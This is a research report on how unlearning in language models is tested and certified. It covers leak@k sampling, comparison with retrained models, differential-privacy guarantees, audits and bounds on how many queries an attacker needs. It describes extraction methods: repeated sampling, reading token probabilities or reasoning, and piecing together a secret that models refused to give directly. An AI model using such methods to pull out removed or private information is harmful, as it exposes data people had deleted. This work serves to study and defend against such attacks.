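The order is not always so stable. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model with the same training data, but a lower rate under sampling at every n. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal using leak@64 on TOFU. RMU looked slightly better than NPO in the ordinary test, leaking on 17.4% of questions compared with 18.6%. At k = 64, NPO leaked on 75.9% and RMU on 96.7%, above the 84.3% for the model before any unlearning. This is one result on a small model, but it shows that a greedy ranking can put a very leaky method near the top.

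A low top-p kept leakage on TOFU nearly flat, while retain scores changed little from one setting to another. A company that hosts a model could therefore fix a low top-p and make a well-supported claim about what its users will see, but the protection ends if someone else controls the settings. Retain scores also don't measure variety, which a low top-p reduces. On MUSE-News, a higher temperature also increased leakage, although top-p still mattered more.

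### Training against the leaks

Ordinary unlearning methods train against a fixed forget set, which usually contains one wording of each fact. Other wordings can survive. RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under LEak@k, searches for those wordings in the model's own answers. It works as follows on TOFU:

1. Unlearn the model in the usual way, for example with GradDiff.
2. Sample 20 answers to each question in the forget set and five to each question in the retain set.
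3. Add every leaking answer to the forget set, and add correct answers about the other authors to the retain set.
4. Unlearn again with the enlarged sets, and repeat from step 2 until the cycle has run three times.

The whole process took about two hours and lowered leak@128 from 0.835 for GradDiff alone to 0.041, or about 16 of the 400 questions. The retain score was the highest in the table. PMC also leaked little, but its retain score was much lower. RULE penalises only the answers that leak, so unlike the entropy term, it is not designed to restrict the variety of answers.

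But on TOFU, the questions RULE trains on are also the test questions, and the same entailment score is used both to find leaks during training and to grade the final answers. The result shows that training can suppress leaks on known questions, but not that the model would withhold the same facts if someone asked differently.

MUSE-News is a fairer test in this respect because the researchers had GPT-4o write new practice questions from the articles and checked that none overlapped with the test. Starting from the BLUR-NPO model, RULE lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68, while leak@1 rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and the retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The much smaller gain may mean RULE works mainly on its practice questions, although the two benchmarks also differ in model, score and kind of text. Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE "an initial step" in their ICML abstract.

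### Zero leakage and the choice of k

Even a leak@k of zero would not prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues show mathematically that when a model's last layer turns internal values into token scores, the scores may not reflect all the information in those values. To look for such information in unlearned models, they trained a probe for each layer, a small decoder that produces answers from the layer's internal values. They trained the probes on 80% of the forget questions and tested them on the rest. On WMDP's biology questions, models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO (a simplified NPO) leaked almost nothing in their answers, yet the probes recovered substantial content. The evidence on TOFU is weaker because each author has 20 questions, and a probe may learn facts from some that help with others.

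This objection matters less for a promise about what users can get by asking, because someone who sees only answers can't read the internal values. For that promise, the harder problem is choosing k, since a model can pass at one k and fail at a larger one. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports attacks on three image models that developers had edited to remove a visual concept. With 100 attempts, none of the attacks succeeded, so a tester who stopped there would have passed all three models. With 10,000, the success rates were 8%, 60% and 65%. These rates were still rising, and they varied more between repeated runs than they did with fewer attempts. The attacks searched for new prompts, so the rates do not carry over to asking one question repeatedly.

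## Judging removal against a model that never saw the material

A model that has never seen a fact can still get it right by guessing. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran their TOFU test on a retrained model that had learned about 180 of the invented authors but not the 20 in the forget set. The scorer counted 16.9% of its answers about those 20 as leaks. When the model answered each question 128 times, at least one answer counted as a leak on 62.2% of the questions. A tester who allows no right answer in 128 tries would fail this model on most questions, even though it never learned about these authors.

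Alternatively, an unlearned model passes if it is no more likely to give the answer than a model retrained without the material, under the same test. The table shows how far each TOFU model's leak@k (the expected score of the most revealing of k answers) lies above or below the retrained model's, in percentage points.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (leak@k itself) | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
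| Before unlearning | +11.9 | +27.6 | +26.4 |
| NPO | +3.7 | +11.1 | +12.3 |
| BLUR-NPO | −6.0 | −7.4 | −7.0 |
| LoUK | −12.0 | −15.9 | −2.0 |
| PMC | −15.9 | −37.7 | −47.3 |
| RULE with GradDiff | −16.8 | −43.6 | −58.1 |

NPO's leak@128 is 74.5%, but a model that never saw the material would still score 62.2%. NPO therefore fails the comparison by 12.3 points rather than 74.5. It eliminated about half of the original model's excess over the model that never saw the material at k = 128, and about two thirds at k = 1. The comparison also cancels some of the scorer's mistakes, because the same scorer grades both models.

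A model can leak less than the retrained model on average and still reveal an answer that the retrained model does not, so a tester has to compare the two models question by question. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a TOFU question asks which field the author Ji-Yeon Park writes about, and the correct answer is leadership. The most revealing of the retrained model's 128 answers was psychology. The BLUR-NPO model produced leadership, although it leaks less on average.

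### Telling memory from luck

Guessing succeeds sooner when a question has fewer plausible answers. With four options, eight independent guesses have a 90% chance of including the right one. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 60 plausible birth years, 128 answers have an 88% chance of including the right year.

Hayes and colleagues found, however, that a model rarely reproduced long exact texts it had never seen. They kept the model fixed and compared emails from its training data with unseen emails from a 2007 spam collection. Even when they required only a 10% chance of success, the extraction rate for the unseen emails was effectively zero until the number of samples passed 50,000. It stayed below 1% at the largest sample counts, while the rate for training emails rose above 5%.

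This check takes little compute because it needs no second model. But the wording of the two collections may differ in how predictable it is, and for short facts that difference could outweigh the effect of memory. Comparing with a retrained model avoids the problem by keeping the question fixed and changing the model. If the retrained model gives the right birth year in 2% of its answers and the unlearned model in 10%, the year is equally easy to guess for both, so the extra 8 percentage points probably come from training on the forget set.

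### A definition of "no more likely"

Researchers make the comparison precise with a definition from differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006 as a way to publish results from a dataset without exposing the people in it. A randomised computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any set of outcomes on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus δ. Someone who sees the outcome therefore learns little about whether a particular record was in the dataset.

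For unlearning, the outcome is a model. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so the same data can produce many different models, each with some probability. Guo and colleagues were among the first to apply the definition to unlearning, in 2020. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a version that unifies several earlier ones. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

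P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and

P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in S) + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution. The probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 1.1 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and about 22,000 when ε = 10. The first inequality limits leftover knowledge, and the second limits overcorrection by restricting how much rarer an outcome can be among unlearned models than among retrained ones.

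*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes the added δ as letting the strict limit fail with a small probability. That probability has to be tiny, because a developer who retrains honestly 99 times in 100 and otherwise releases the original model unchanged would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. Koloskova and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 in their experiments.

The definition also allows more than one meaning of "retrained". Koloskova and colleagues mostly compare with a model trained without the forget set and then put through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to forget. If the procedure adds noise to the weights, both models receive it. The guarantee therefore concerns traces of the data and not the model's quality, so a procedure that overwrote every model with the same random numbers would satisfy it perfectly.

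### Guarantees on the weights

A guarantee of this kind does not contain N, but it covers any number of sampled answers because of a property called post-processing. Anything an attacker does with a model, such as drawing a million answers and checking each one, is a computation that takes the model as its input. If two models are statistically close, the results of the same computation on them are just as close. In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), Hsu, Niroula and colleagues state this property for any function of the model, random or not.

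Let S be the set of models against which a given attack succeeds. The first inequality then becomes

P(attack succeeds on unlearned model) ≤ e^ε × P(attack succeeds on retrained model) + δ.

Suppose ε = 1, δ is negligible, and an attacker who uses the whole attempt budget has a 1% chance of success against the retrained model. The attacker's chance against the unlearned model is then at most 2.7%. A bigger budget may raise the 1%, but the factor stays at 2.7. The same argument applies to events other than attacks, and *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses it to bound the chance that a model performs badly.

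A value of ε that is adequate for a password can be almost useless for a fact that is easy to guess, such as a home town. On TOFU, the retrained model succeeds on 62.2% of questions within 128 answers, and multiplying that by 2.7 gives a limit above 100%. The second inequality gives a slightly better limit. The retrained model fails on 37.8% of questions, so the unlearned model must fail on at least 37.8% / 2.7, or about 14%. It could therefore leak on as many as 86%, barely below the 88.6% measured before unlearning. With ε = 0.1, the limit falls to about 66%.

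The probabilities in the definition also average over training runs, whereas a company releases one particular model. Hsu and colleagues proved that, for image classifiers, a specific unlearned model and a specific retrained model can disagree on slightly altered versions of forgotten images even when the guarantee holds. In their bound, the probability of such a disagreement scales with 2δ / (1 − e^(−ε)), which is about 3 in 100,000 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They found a larger effect when they tested existing unlearning methods. For more than 7% of forgotten images in the CIFAR-10 collection, small alterations exposed knowledge that a retrained model lacked. A tester who asks both models only the original questions could miss a similar difference.

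### Guarantees on each answer

A developer can also limit the probabilities of individual answers and leave the weights unprotected. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a limit of this kind called near access-freeness. Their starting point is that copyright infringement requires both access to a work and substantial similarity to it. For each protected work they therefore imagine a "safe" model trained without access to that work. A model is near access-free within b bits if, for every prompt and every possible answer,

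P(answer | prompt) ≤ 2^b × P_safe(answer | prompt).

(This report uses b where the paper uses k, because k already stands for the number of answers in leak@k.) Summing over all the answers that resemble the work shows that the real model is at most 2^b times as likely as the safe model to produce a copy. If b = 10 and the safe model would copy a long passage by accident once in a trillion answers, the real model would do so at most about once in a billion.

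One way to build such a model is to divide the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every answer the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales so that they sum to one. A passage that only one of the models has memorised stays improbable. The cost in bits depends on how much the two models agree:

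b ≤ −log₂(1 − d),

where d is the total variation distance between their answers, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If they overlap by half, b is at most 1 and a copy is at most twice as likely as from the safe model. Vyas and colleagues tried a variant on small images, planting many copies of two pictures in the training data. Each half-model had memorised one of the pictures, but the combination was protected against producing either.

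Vyas and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy their definition while its weights encode the whole training set. Differential privacy would rule out such a model. They argue that the two guarantees differ because they serve different purposes. A few leaked bits about a person's medical diagnosis may violate privacy, but a few bits of a novel are too little to count as copying.

The effect of sampling many answers depends on how the attacker uses them. If the attacker repeats one prompt until a complete copy appears, both models become more likely to produce one as the number of answers N grows, but the ratio of their probabilities never exceeds 2^b. An attacker who combines answers can gain much more, because the factors multiply and the limit on the ratio becomes 2^(Nb). With b = 0.01, that limit is about 1.007 for one answer and about 1,000 for a thousand.

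Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that, for any divergence bound b above zero, some models satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user reconstruct the whole training set with more than 99% probability. The safe model in the proof outputs only random bits. With b = 0.1, for example, a coin that should be fair may land on one side 53.6% of the time, and the favoured side can encode one bit of the hidden data. One toss reveals almost nothing, but about 1,900 tosses identify the favoured side with 99.9% reliability. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/b.

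The proof uses artificial models, and Cohen allows that near access-freeness may still protect people in many natural settings. But the proof shows that a per-answer limit can't be treated as a limit on everything an attacker can extract. Another weakness can be exploited with a single prompt. In the two-model construction, b depends on the prompt, and Cohen describes a version in which a summary of a work's ideas, without any of its wording, makes the model print the work every time.

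Cohen proposes that developers protect works during training by using differential privacy. Its guarantee covers everything a user later does with the model, because it is preserved under post-processing. The risk that a careful user copies something by accident is then at most roughly e^ε × β × W, where β is the user's chance of copying with a model that lacked the work and W is the number of protected works in the data. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, e^ε × W is about 30 million, so a user who accepts a 10% risk would need β below about 3 in a billion. Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical.

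### Facts that appear in many documents

Cohen's theorem also assumes that no protected work contributes to more than one item in the training data. Differential privacy protects one record at a time, and the protection weakens when the same fact appears in several. The standard rule, which Koloskova and colleagues use, is called group privacy: a computation that is (ε, δ)-private for one record is

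(gε, g × e^(gε) × δ)-private

for a group of g records. With ε = 0.1, the factor for one document is 1.1. For a hundred documents ε becomes 10 and the factor is about 22,000. If an attack on the retrained model succeeded once in a million times, the guarantee would allow a success rate of 2.2%. Hazardous knowledge often appears in many documents, because textbooks, articles and web pages repeat the same facts.

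Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start, shows how fast this happens in practice. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A secret that occurs in one sequence is well protected, since the factor is about 7.4. But the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For seven copies, the factor is about 1.2 million. For a fact in ten sequences, the added term alone is 0.53, and for eleven it exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer sets any limit. These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be far lower.

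This objection can be answered for unlearning, because its guarantee covers the whole forget set at once. Koloskova and colleagues removed 10% of the training data under a single ε of 1. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, their method reached 60% accuracy, while differentially private training never exceeded 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

The developer still has to list every document that contains the material. This is easy for an invented author but may be impossible for a subject such as computer security. Judging by the word matches in *SHRED*, WMDP's own texts omit much of what its computer security questions test, so a model that matched a retrained one perfectly on those texts could still answer many of the questions.

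### What a retrained model can work out

Even if the forget set is complete, a model retrained without it can still reason from the rest of its data. If that model could derive a dangerous procedure from general science, an unlearned model that matched it would be just as dangerous. The comparison measures what the forget set contributed, which may be only part of what the model can do.

Whether this is a flaw depends on why the developer wants the material gone. People who ask a company to delete their records can reasonably expect it to undo the effect of those records, but not to stop a model from guessing that someone with a Polish surname may have Polish relatives. With hazardous knowledge, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at the answer, so a developer would also need an absolute limit on how often the model gives it, which even a retrained model might exceed.

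In copyright, Vyas and colleagues justify the comparison by the rule that two people who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann reply, as Cohen reports, that it is no defence to say you would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. If the remaining data contains quotations and pirated copies of a novel, a model trained without the official text may still reproduce it, so matching that model proves little.

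### When an unlearned model leaks too little

RULE trains a model against its own leaking answers. When asked a randomly chosen question from TOFU's 400 forget questions, the resulting model leaks about 0.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the retrained model. If a tester asks each question once, the RULE model should give fewer than one leaking answer and the retrained model about 68, so the tester could easily tell them apart. By the second inequality, with δ negligible, ε must be at least the logarithm of the ratio of the two leak rates, or about 5. This is only a rough estimate because the published scores come from one model of each kind.

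The same calculation for NPO gives a minimum ε of about 0.2 from one answer and 0.4 from 128. This crude test puts NPO closer to the retrained model than RULE is, although NPO leaks 18 times as much at k = 128. These figures are only lower limits, so a finer test might find larger differences for NPO. Still, a developer who follows the definition strictly would have to reject RULE for leaking too little.

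For private data, there is a good reason to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the material. The answer to the MUSE-News question about the bus route, for example, is 669. If a retrained model names 667, 668, 669 and 670 about equally often, an unlearned model that names only 667, 668 and 670 reveals the answer by omission. An attacker who can draw a thousand answers would notice that 669 was missing, and would also learn that someone had asked for this item to be removed.

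With hazardous knowledge, by contrast, an attacker gains little from discovering that a developer has removed a subject from the model, unless the gaps are as easy to read as in the bus example. In that case, a developer could keep only the first inequality, which limits leaks but allows the model to reveal less about the subject than a retrained one would. The post-processing argument requires only the first inequality, so the limit on an attacker's success would still hold.

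### The cost of a comparison

Developers turn to unlearning because retraining is too expensive, so a test that requires a retrained model may be impractical for them. This is less of a problem for research, because retrained models are available for TOFU and MUSE. Researchers can use these to test a method, then apply it to a large model without retraining that model. This assumes the method behaves the same way on knowledge learned from many sources during the original training as on invented authors learned in a short training run afterward.

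A mathematical guarantee avoids the expense of training a reference model. Koloskova and colleagues point out that theirs exists only in the proof, which instead needs conditions that the developer can enforce or check. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covers developers who no longer have the original training data. Its method substitutes a similar dataset and adds more noise the more the two datasets differ. In practice the developer has to estimate that difference, which weakens the guarantee. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, meaning that the error surface is a single bowl with one lowest point, and neural networks, including language models, do not have such a loss.

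"Certified" unlearning does not always mean closeness to a retrained model, so readers have to check what each certificate compares. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) gives a different guarantee and uses as baselines two older methods that do certify such closeness. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* estimates a leak rate from samples and adds allowances for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that detect leaks. Its theorem also contains an ε and a δ, but there they are a margin of error and a confidence level.

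### How far certification has reached

Koloskova and colleagues' method works on ordinary neural networks without assumptions about the shape of the loss. It proceeds as follows:

1. Shrink the trained model's weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most a fixed radius.
2. Take a training step on the retain set, with a cap on how far the step can move the weights.
3. Add random noise to every weight, and repeat from step 2 until the proof gives the desired ε and δ.
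4. Continue with ordinary training on the retain set to repair the damage.

Only the starting weights depend on the forget set, and each round of noise blurs what remains of them. The simplest alternative adds all the noise at once, with a standard deviation of

C × √(8 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

per weight, where C is the radius. For C = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 this is about 194 per weight, in a model whose weights together have length 20. In one of the paper's runs with the same radius, the repeated method used noise of 0.25 per step for 30 steps. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then overtook that of a model retrained from scratch after about one further pass through the data.

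The savings were modest. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% accuracy in 23 passes, compared with 30. The gap narrowed as the computing budget grew. The networks were tiny, with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The researchers also certified a larger image model, ResNet-18, but they applied unlearning only to a small three-layer network at its end, since the rest was trained on public data. On CIFAR-100, unlearning took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining took 34.

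The researchers expect the method to have trouble with very large models. Noise of 0.25 on each of 20,000 weights has a total length of about 35. On a billion weights the length is about 7,900, which would overwhelm the model if the radius stayed the same. The gap that Shankar and colleagues found between unlearned and retrained language models was still open in mid-2026, when their survey ends.

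For language models, the formal guarantees have instead come from private training. *VaultGemma* limits how much any one sequence can change the weights at each step, then adds noise. To reduce the effect of the noise, the developers averaged each step over about 518,000 sequences, using 2,048 chips. They prompted the finished model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and found no continuation that matched the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model trained without privacy had shown some memorisation. The guarantee also covers repeated sampling, which this test does not.

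Private training reduced VaultGemma's factual knowledge. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, compared with 39.8% for a non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. Its developers judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Part of this loss probably results from the privacy guarantee itself, because a model that can learn very little from any one sequence will have difficulty learning facts that appear in only a few. Private training also has to be used from the start, because applying it only to later fine-tuning leaves in place whatever the model memorised earlier.

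### What audits can show

An audit looks for evidence that ε is larger than a developer claims. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) ran repeated trials in which they added a random half of a pool of examples to the training data, trained a model and then unlearned that half. The auditor examined the unlearned model and guessed which examples it had been trained on. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be no better than chance. The more often they are right, the larger ε must be, and a formula converts the auditor's score into a lower limit on ε with 95% confidence.

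On CIFAR-100, the limit varied widely between methods. It was about zero for Koloskova and colleagues' method. With a randomly chosen forget set, it was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by further training, and 81.5 for further training on the retain set alone. Values this high are far too high for any useful guarantee, but they do not mean that an attacker can easily read out a single image. The auditor pooled guesses about 3,000 images in each run, which combined many faint traces.

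The method with the highest limit, 142.5, had a mathematical proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss and the network's loss was not convex. A developer could have cited the theorem in good faith, and only the audit would have shown that it did not apply.

A low limit is much weaker evidence than a high one, because an audit can disprove a claim of removal but cannot establish one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set the target ε for Koloskova and colleagues' method as high as 100,000, where the guarantee is meaningless, and the audit's limit was still about zero. Either the method removes far more than its proof requires or the audit is too weak to detect what remains. On two simpler problems for which the mathematics is better understood, the best limits were about 11 and 2.3, against a certified ε of 100.

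The results also depend heavily on the task. The limit for gradient ascent was 79.5 on images but only 0.17 for a small model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time, which is the closest the study comes to a language model. For the uncertified methods, the audit took 50 rounds of training and unlearning to calibrate the guesses and another 10 to score them. Repeating that for a large language model would take far more computation than the single retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

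## Judging removal by how much an attacker learns in total

Counting leaks can overstate or understate what an attacker learns. If a model's answers are spread evenly over 60 birth years, the right one will probably appear within 128 answers. Leak@128 is then high, but the attacker has no reason to prefer that year to the other 59. Even an attacker who can check years gains nothing, because they could have checked all 60 without the model. Conversely, a model that outputs every plausible bus route except the correct one, 669, never leaks, but an attacker can infer the answer from the omission.

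A tester can avoid both errors by measuring how much all the answers together raise an attacker's confidence in the right conclusion. Answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that commercial models refused every direct request for a secret number in their prompts, but most revealed it through many ordinary replies.

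### Impermissible information leakage

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure of this kind, which they call impermissible information leakage:

leakage = belief after × log₂(belief after / belief before).

The attacker's belief is the probability they assign to the right answer, measured before and after the exchange with the model. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, but base 2 gives the result in bits.

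Suppose an invented author was born in one of four towns. The attacker starts with no preference, so their belief in the right town is 0.25. If the model's answers raise it to 0.5, the leakage is 0.5 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. If they raise it to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6, or about 1.66 bits. Certainty would give 2 bits, the maximum for this question. If the answers mislead the attacker and belief falls to 0.1, the leakage is about −0.13 bits.

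The formula includes the first factor because the logarithm alone would give the same score to a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as to a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Both are ninefold increases, but after the first, the attacker still thinks the right answer very unlikely. With the extra factor, the first rise scores 0.03 bits and the second scores 2.85 bits.

Glukhov and colleagues used questions from WMDP, with a second language model as the attacker. They recorded the probabilities it gave to the four options before and after it received the first model's responses. This makes the measurement automatic, but the result depends on the attacker model. A small model may fail to use a response that a biologist would find decisive. It may also become more confident just from working on the question for longer, so a fair baseline would give it the same amount of work without the first model's responses.

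The leakage measure uses what the attacker already knew as its baseline, rather than what a retrained model could work out. It therefore counts a dangerous procedure in full if the attacker did not know it, even if the model derived it from general science.

### A limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues turn the measure into a guarantee called information censorship. The developer specifies the forbidden conclusions and a set of possible attackers with different starting beliefs. A system satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leakage over k exchanges is at most ε for every attacker in the set and every choice of k questions. This ε is an amount of information, unlike the ε in differential privacy.

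A change in an attacker's beliefs counts only if it moves them towards a forbidden conclusion. The developer has no reason to object if the model convinces an attacker of something false. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, would count that change in belief too.

No developer can check every combination of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues start with a limit of ε on each single exchange. Their theorem then says that

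total expected leakage ≤ kε + dependence.

The dependence term measures how well the answers predict one another once the right conclusion is known. If the right conclusion fully determines each answer, this term is zero and the total should be at most kε.

A small example contradicts the theorem. An author comes from one of five equally likely towns: one on the northern coast, two inland in the north, and two on the southern coast. The correct town is the one on the northern coast. One answer mentions the north and another mentions the coast. Either clue alone leaves three possible towns, raises the attacker's belief in the correct one from 0.2 to 0.33, and leaks 0.25 bits. Together the clues identify the town and leak 2.32 bits. The theorem's limit is only 0.49 bits, because the town determines both clues and the dependence term is therefore zero. The proof averages over all the towns the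 attacker thinks possible, which makes the figures smaller, but the total is still 0.46 bits, above the limit of 0.29.

The proof's last step is wrong because it sums over every conclusion, while the measure includes only the forbidden ones. The rule does hold for ordinary mutual information. By that measure, each clue gives 0.97 bits about which of the five towns is right, and the two together give 1.52 bits, less than the sum of 1.94. A developer who wants to control the total by limiting each exchange should therefore use mutual information, although this also restricts what people learn about permitted conclusions.

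### Random refusals and lost usefulness

To meet a limit on each exchange, Glukhov and colleagues propose refusing at random, an idea they adapt from a survey method that protects respondents' privacy. The system passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank. Expected leakage falls in proportion to t, so the developer sets

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one answer),

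or t = 1 if the ratio is above 1.

In the example with four towns, one unrestricted answer can leak at most 2 bits. A limit of 0.1 bits per exchange gives t = 0.05, so the system answers one request in 20. Someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one real answer. If every real answer names the town, the expected leakage is 0.8 bits, which is within the limit of 1 bit for ten exchanges. After 100 requests, the chance is 99.4% and the limit is 10 bits, five times the 2 bits there are to learn. A persistent attacker can therefore overcome random refusal in the same way as a low residual probability. To keep the total below 0.1 bits over 100 requests, the system could answer only one request in 2,000.

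This makes responses less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a blank response is worth nothing, the expected usefulness of a response is exactly t times what it was before. In the last example, users would lose 99.95% of the expected usefulness on every question the system covers.

A second theorem applies to any system that keeps leakage from one exchange below ε. It limits how much an honest user can learn about their own question to the sum of

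- ε,
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the forbidden answer, and
- what the response reveals about permitted conclusions.

If the user asks the forbidden question itself, the middle term is zero, and the user can learn little more than ε about the forbidden answer. If the user wants a recipe, knowing the author's birthplace would not help, so the middle term is large and the theorem barely restricts the model. The theorem therefore implies a loss of usefulness only where honest users' questions overlap with the forbidden subject, although Glukhov and colleagues call the loss inevitable. Random refusal loses more usefulness than the theorem requires if the system applies it to every question.

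*SNEAK* (2026), a benchmark of how well models communicate without revealing a secret, found a similar conflict in practice. Generic messages leaked less but were less useful, and no model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage.

### Bits leaked per query

A developer who knows how much each answer reveals would also like to know how many answers an attacker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, offer a formula. They write I for the mutual information between one response and whatever the attacker wants to find out. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. If the attacker accepts a probability η of being wrong (the paper writes ε), they state that the attacker needs at least

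N ≥ log₂(1/η) / I

queries. At 0.01 bits per query and a 1% chance of error, that makes 665. Halving the leak rate doubles the number, while cutting the error to 0.1% adds only 332. If the formula were right, a company could measure I, cap the number of requests below N and know that no attacker would reach the chosen accuracy.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which says that someone who is still very uncertain must often guess wrong. For a target with K possible values, the form printed in *Quantum information theory* amounts to

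h(η) + η × log₂(K − 1) ≥ remaining uncertainty,

where h(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η). With a yes-or-no target, K is 2 and the second term disappears. The attacker starts with at most one bit of uncertainty, and N queries remove at most N × I bits. When yes and no are equally likely at the start, Fano's inequality therefore gives

N ≥ (1 − h(η)) / I.

This is at most 1/I, however small η is, because a yes-or-no question never takes more than one bit to settle. The published formula requires 6.6 bits at an error of 1%.

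The error comes near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin note that the left side of Fano's inequality is below log₂(1/η), and conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/η). The inequality implies only that N × I exceeds the starting uncertainty minus log₂(1/η). For a yes-or-no target and any η below one half, that difference is negative, so the result gives no useful lower bound on N × I. Kaneko and Baldwin kept the same proof in the version published at NeurIPS 2025.

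The formula itself is also wrong for yes-or-no targets. If a model always answers such a question truthfully, one query reveals the full bit, but the formula requires seven for an error of 1%. It also fails at low leak rates. Suppose 1% of a model's answers correctly state whether an invented author used a pen name, and the rest reveal nothing. An attacker who starts with even odds gains an average of 0.01 bits per query. If none of the N answers states the fact, the attacker guesses and is wrong half the time, so the chance of error is 0.99^N / 2. The table compares the number of queries this attacker needs with the two supposed minimums.

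| Accepted error | Published formula | Fano's inequality | Needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 333 | 54 | 161 |
| 1% | 665 | 92 | 390 |
| 0.1% | 997 | 99 | 619 |

The mistake makes a model look safer than it is. A company that relied on the formula might allow 600 queries, expecting every attacker to be wrong more than 1% of the time. After 600 queries, the attacker in the example would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

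In the example, the number of queries does grow with the logarithm of 1/η, and a different argument shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when leak rates are low. Let B be the overlap between the answers a model gives when the truth is yes and when it is no, that is, the sum of √(P(answer | yes) × P(answer | no)) over all answers. For N independent answers the overlap is B^N, and the chance of error is at least B^(2N) / 4. With even starting odds, B is also at least 1 − I. Together these give

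N ≥ ln(1/(4η)) / (−2 ln(1 − I)),

which is 161 queries for a leak rate of 0.01 bits and an error of 1%. This is a safe minimum, about a quarter of the published one.

Most unlearning targets have more than two possible values. For K equally likely values, the standard form of Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, leads to

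N ≥ ((1 − η) × log₂ K − 1) / I.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this bound, which is correct under their assumption that responses are independent once the target is fixed. For K = 2, the bound is negative and rules nothing out. At an error of 1%, it implies their simpler formula once there are about 211 candidates. For a million candidates, it requires about 1,870 queries at 0.01 bits each, nearly three times what the simpler formula gives. With many candidates, the simpler formula understates how many queries an attacker needs, because the number of candidates matters more than the accepted error.

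### Showing token probabilities or reasoning

Kaneko and Baldwin also measured leak rates and query counts on seven models. In one of their three tasks, the attacker was given only the title of a Wikibooks article that they had removed by unlearning, and tried to recover the text. They counted an attempt as successful if its ROUGE-L score against the original was at least 0.80. Across the tasks, an attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Showing token probabilities as well reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

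An attacker who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples. If the first token of a secret has probability 0.001, it appears about once in a thousand samples, but a host that displays token probabilities reveals that probability in one response. Reasoning text also helps the attacker, because it can contain facts that the final answer leaves out.

When the attacker adapted each query to earlier responses, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leak rate. On logarithmic scales, the slopes for the seven models ranged from −0.97 to −1.03, where exact inverse proportion would give −1. This relationship did not hold when the attacker did not adapt the queries. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3, or top-p from 0.95 to 0.5, reduced the leak rate and raised the number of queries, which is consistent with what Reisizadeh and colleagues found about top-p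 on TOFU.

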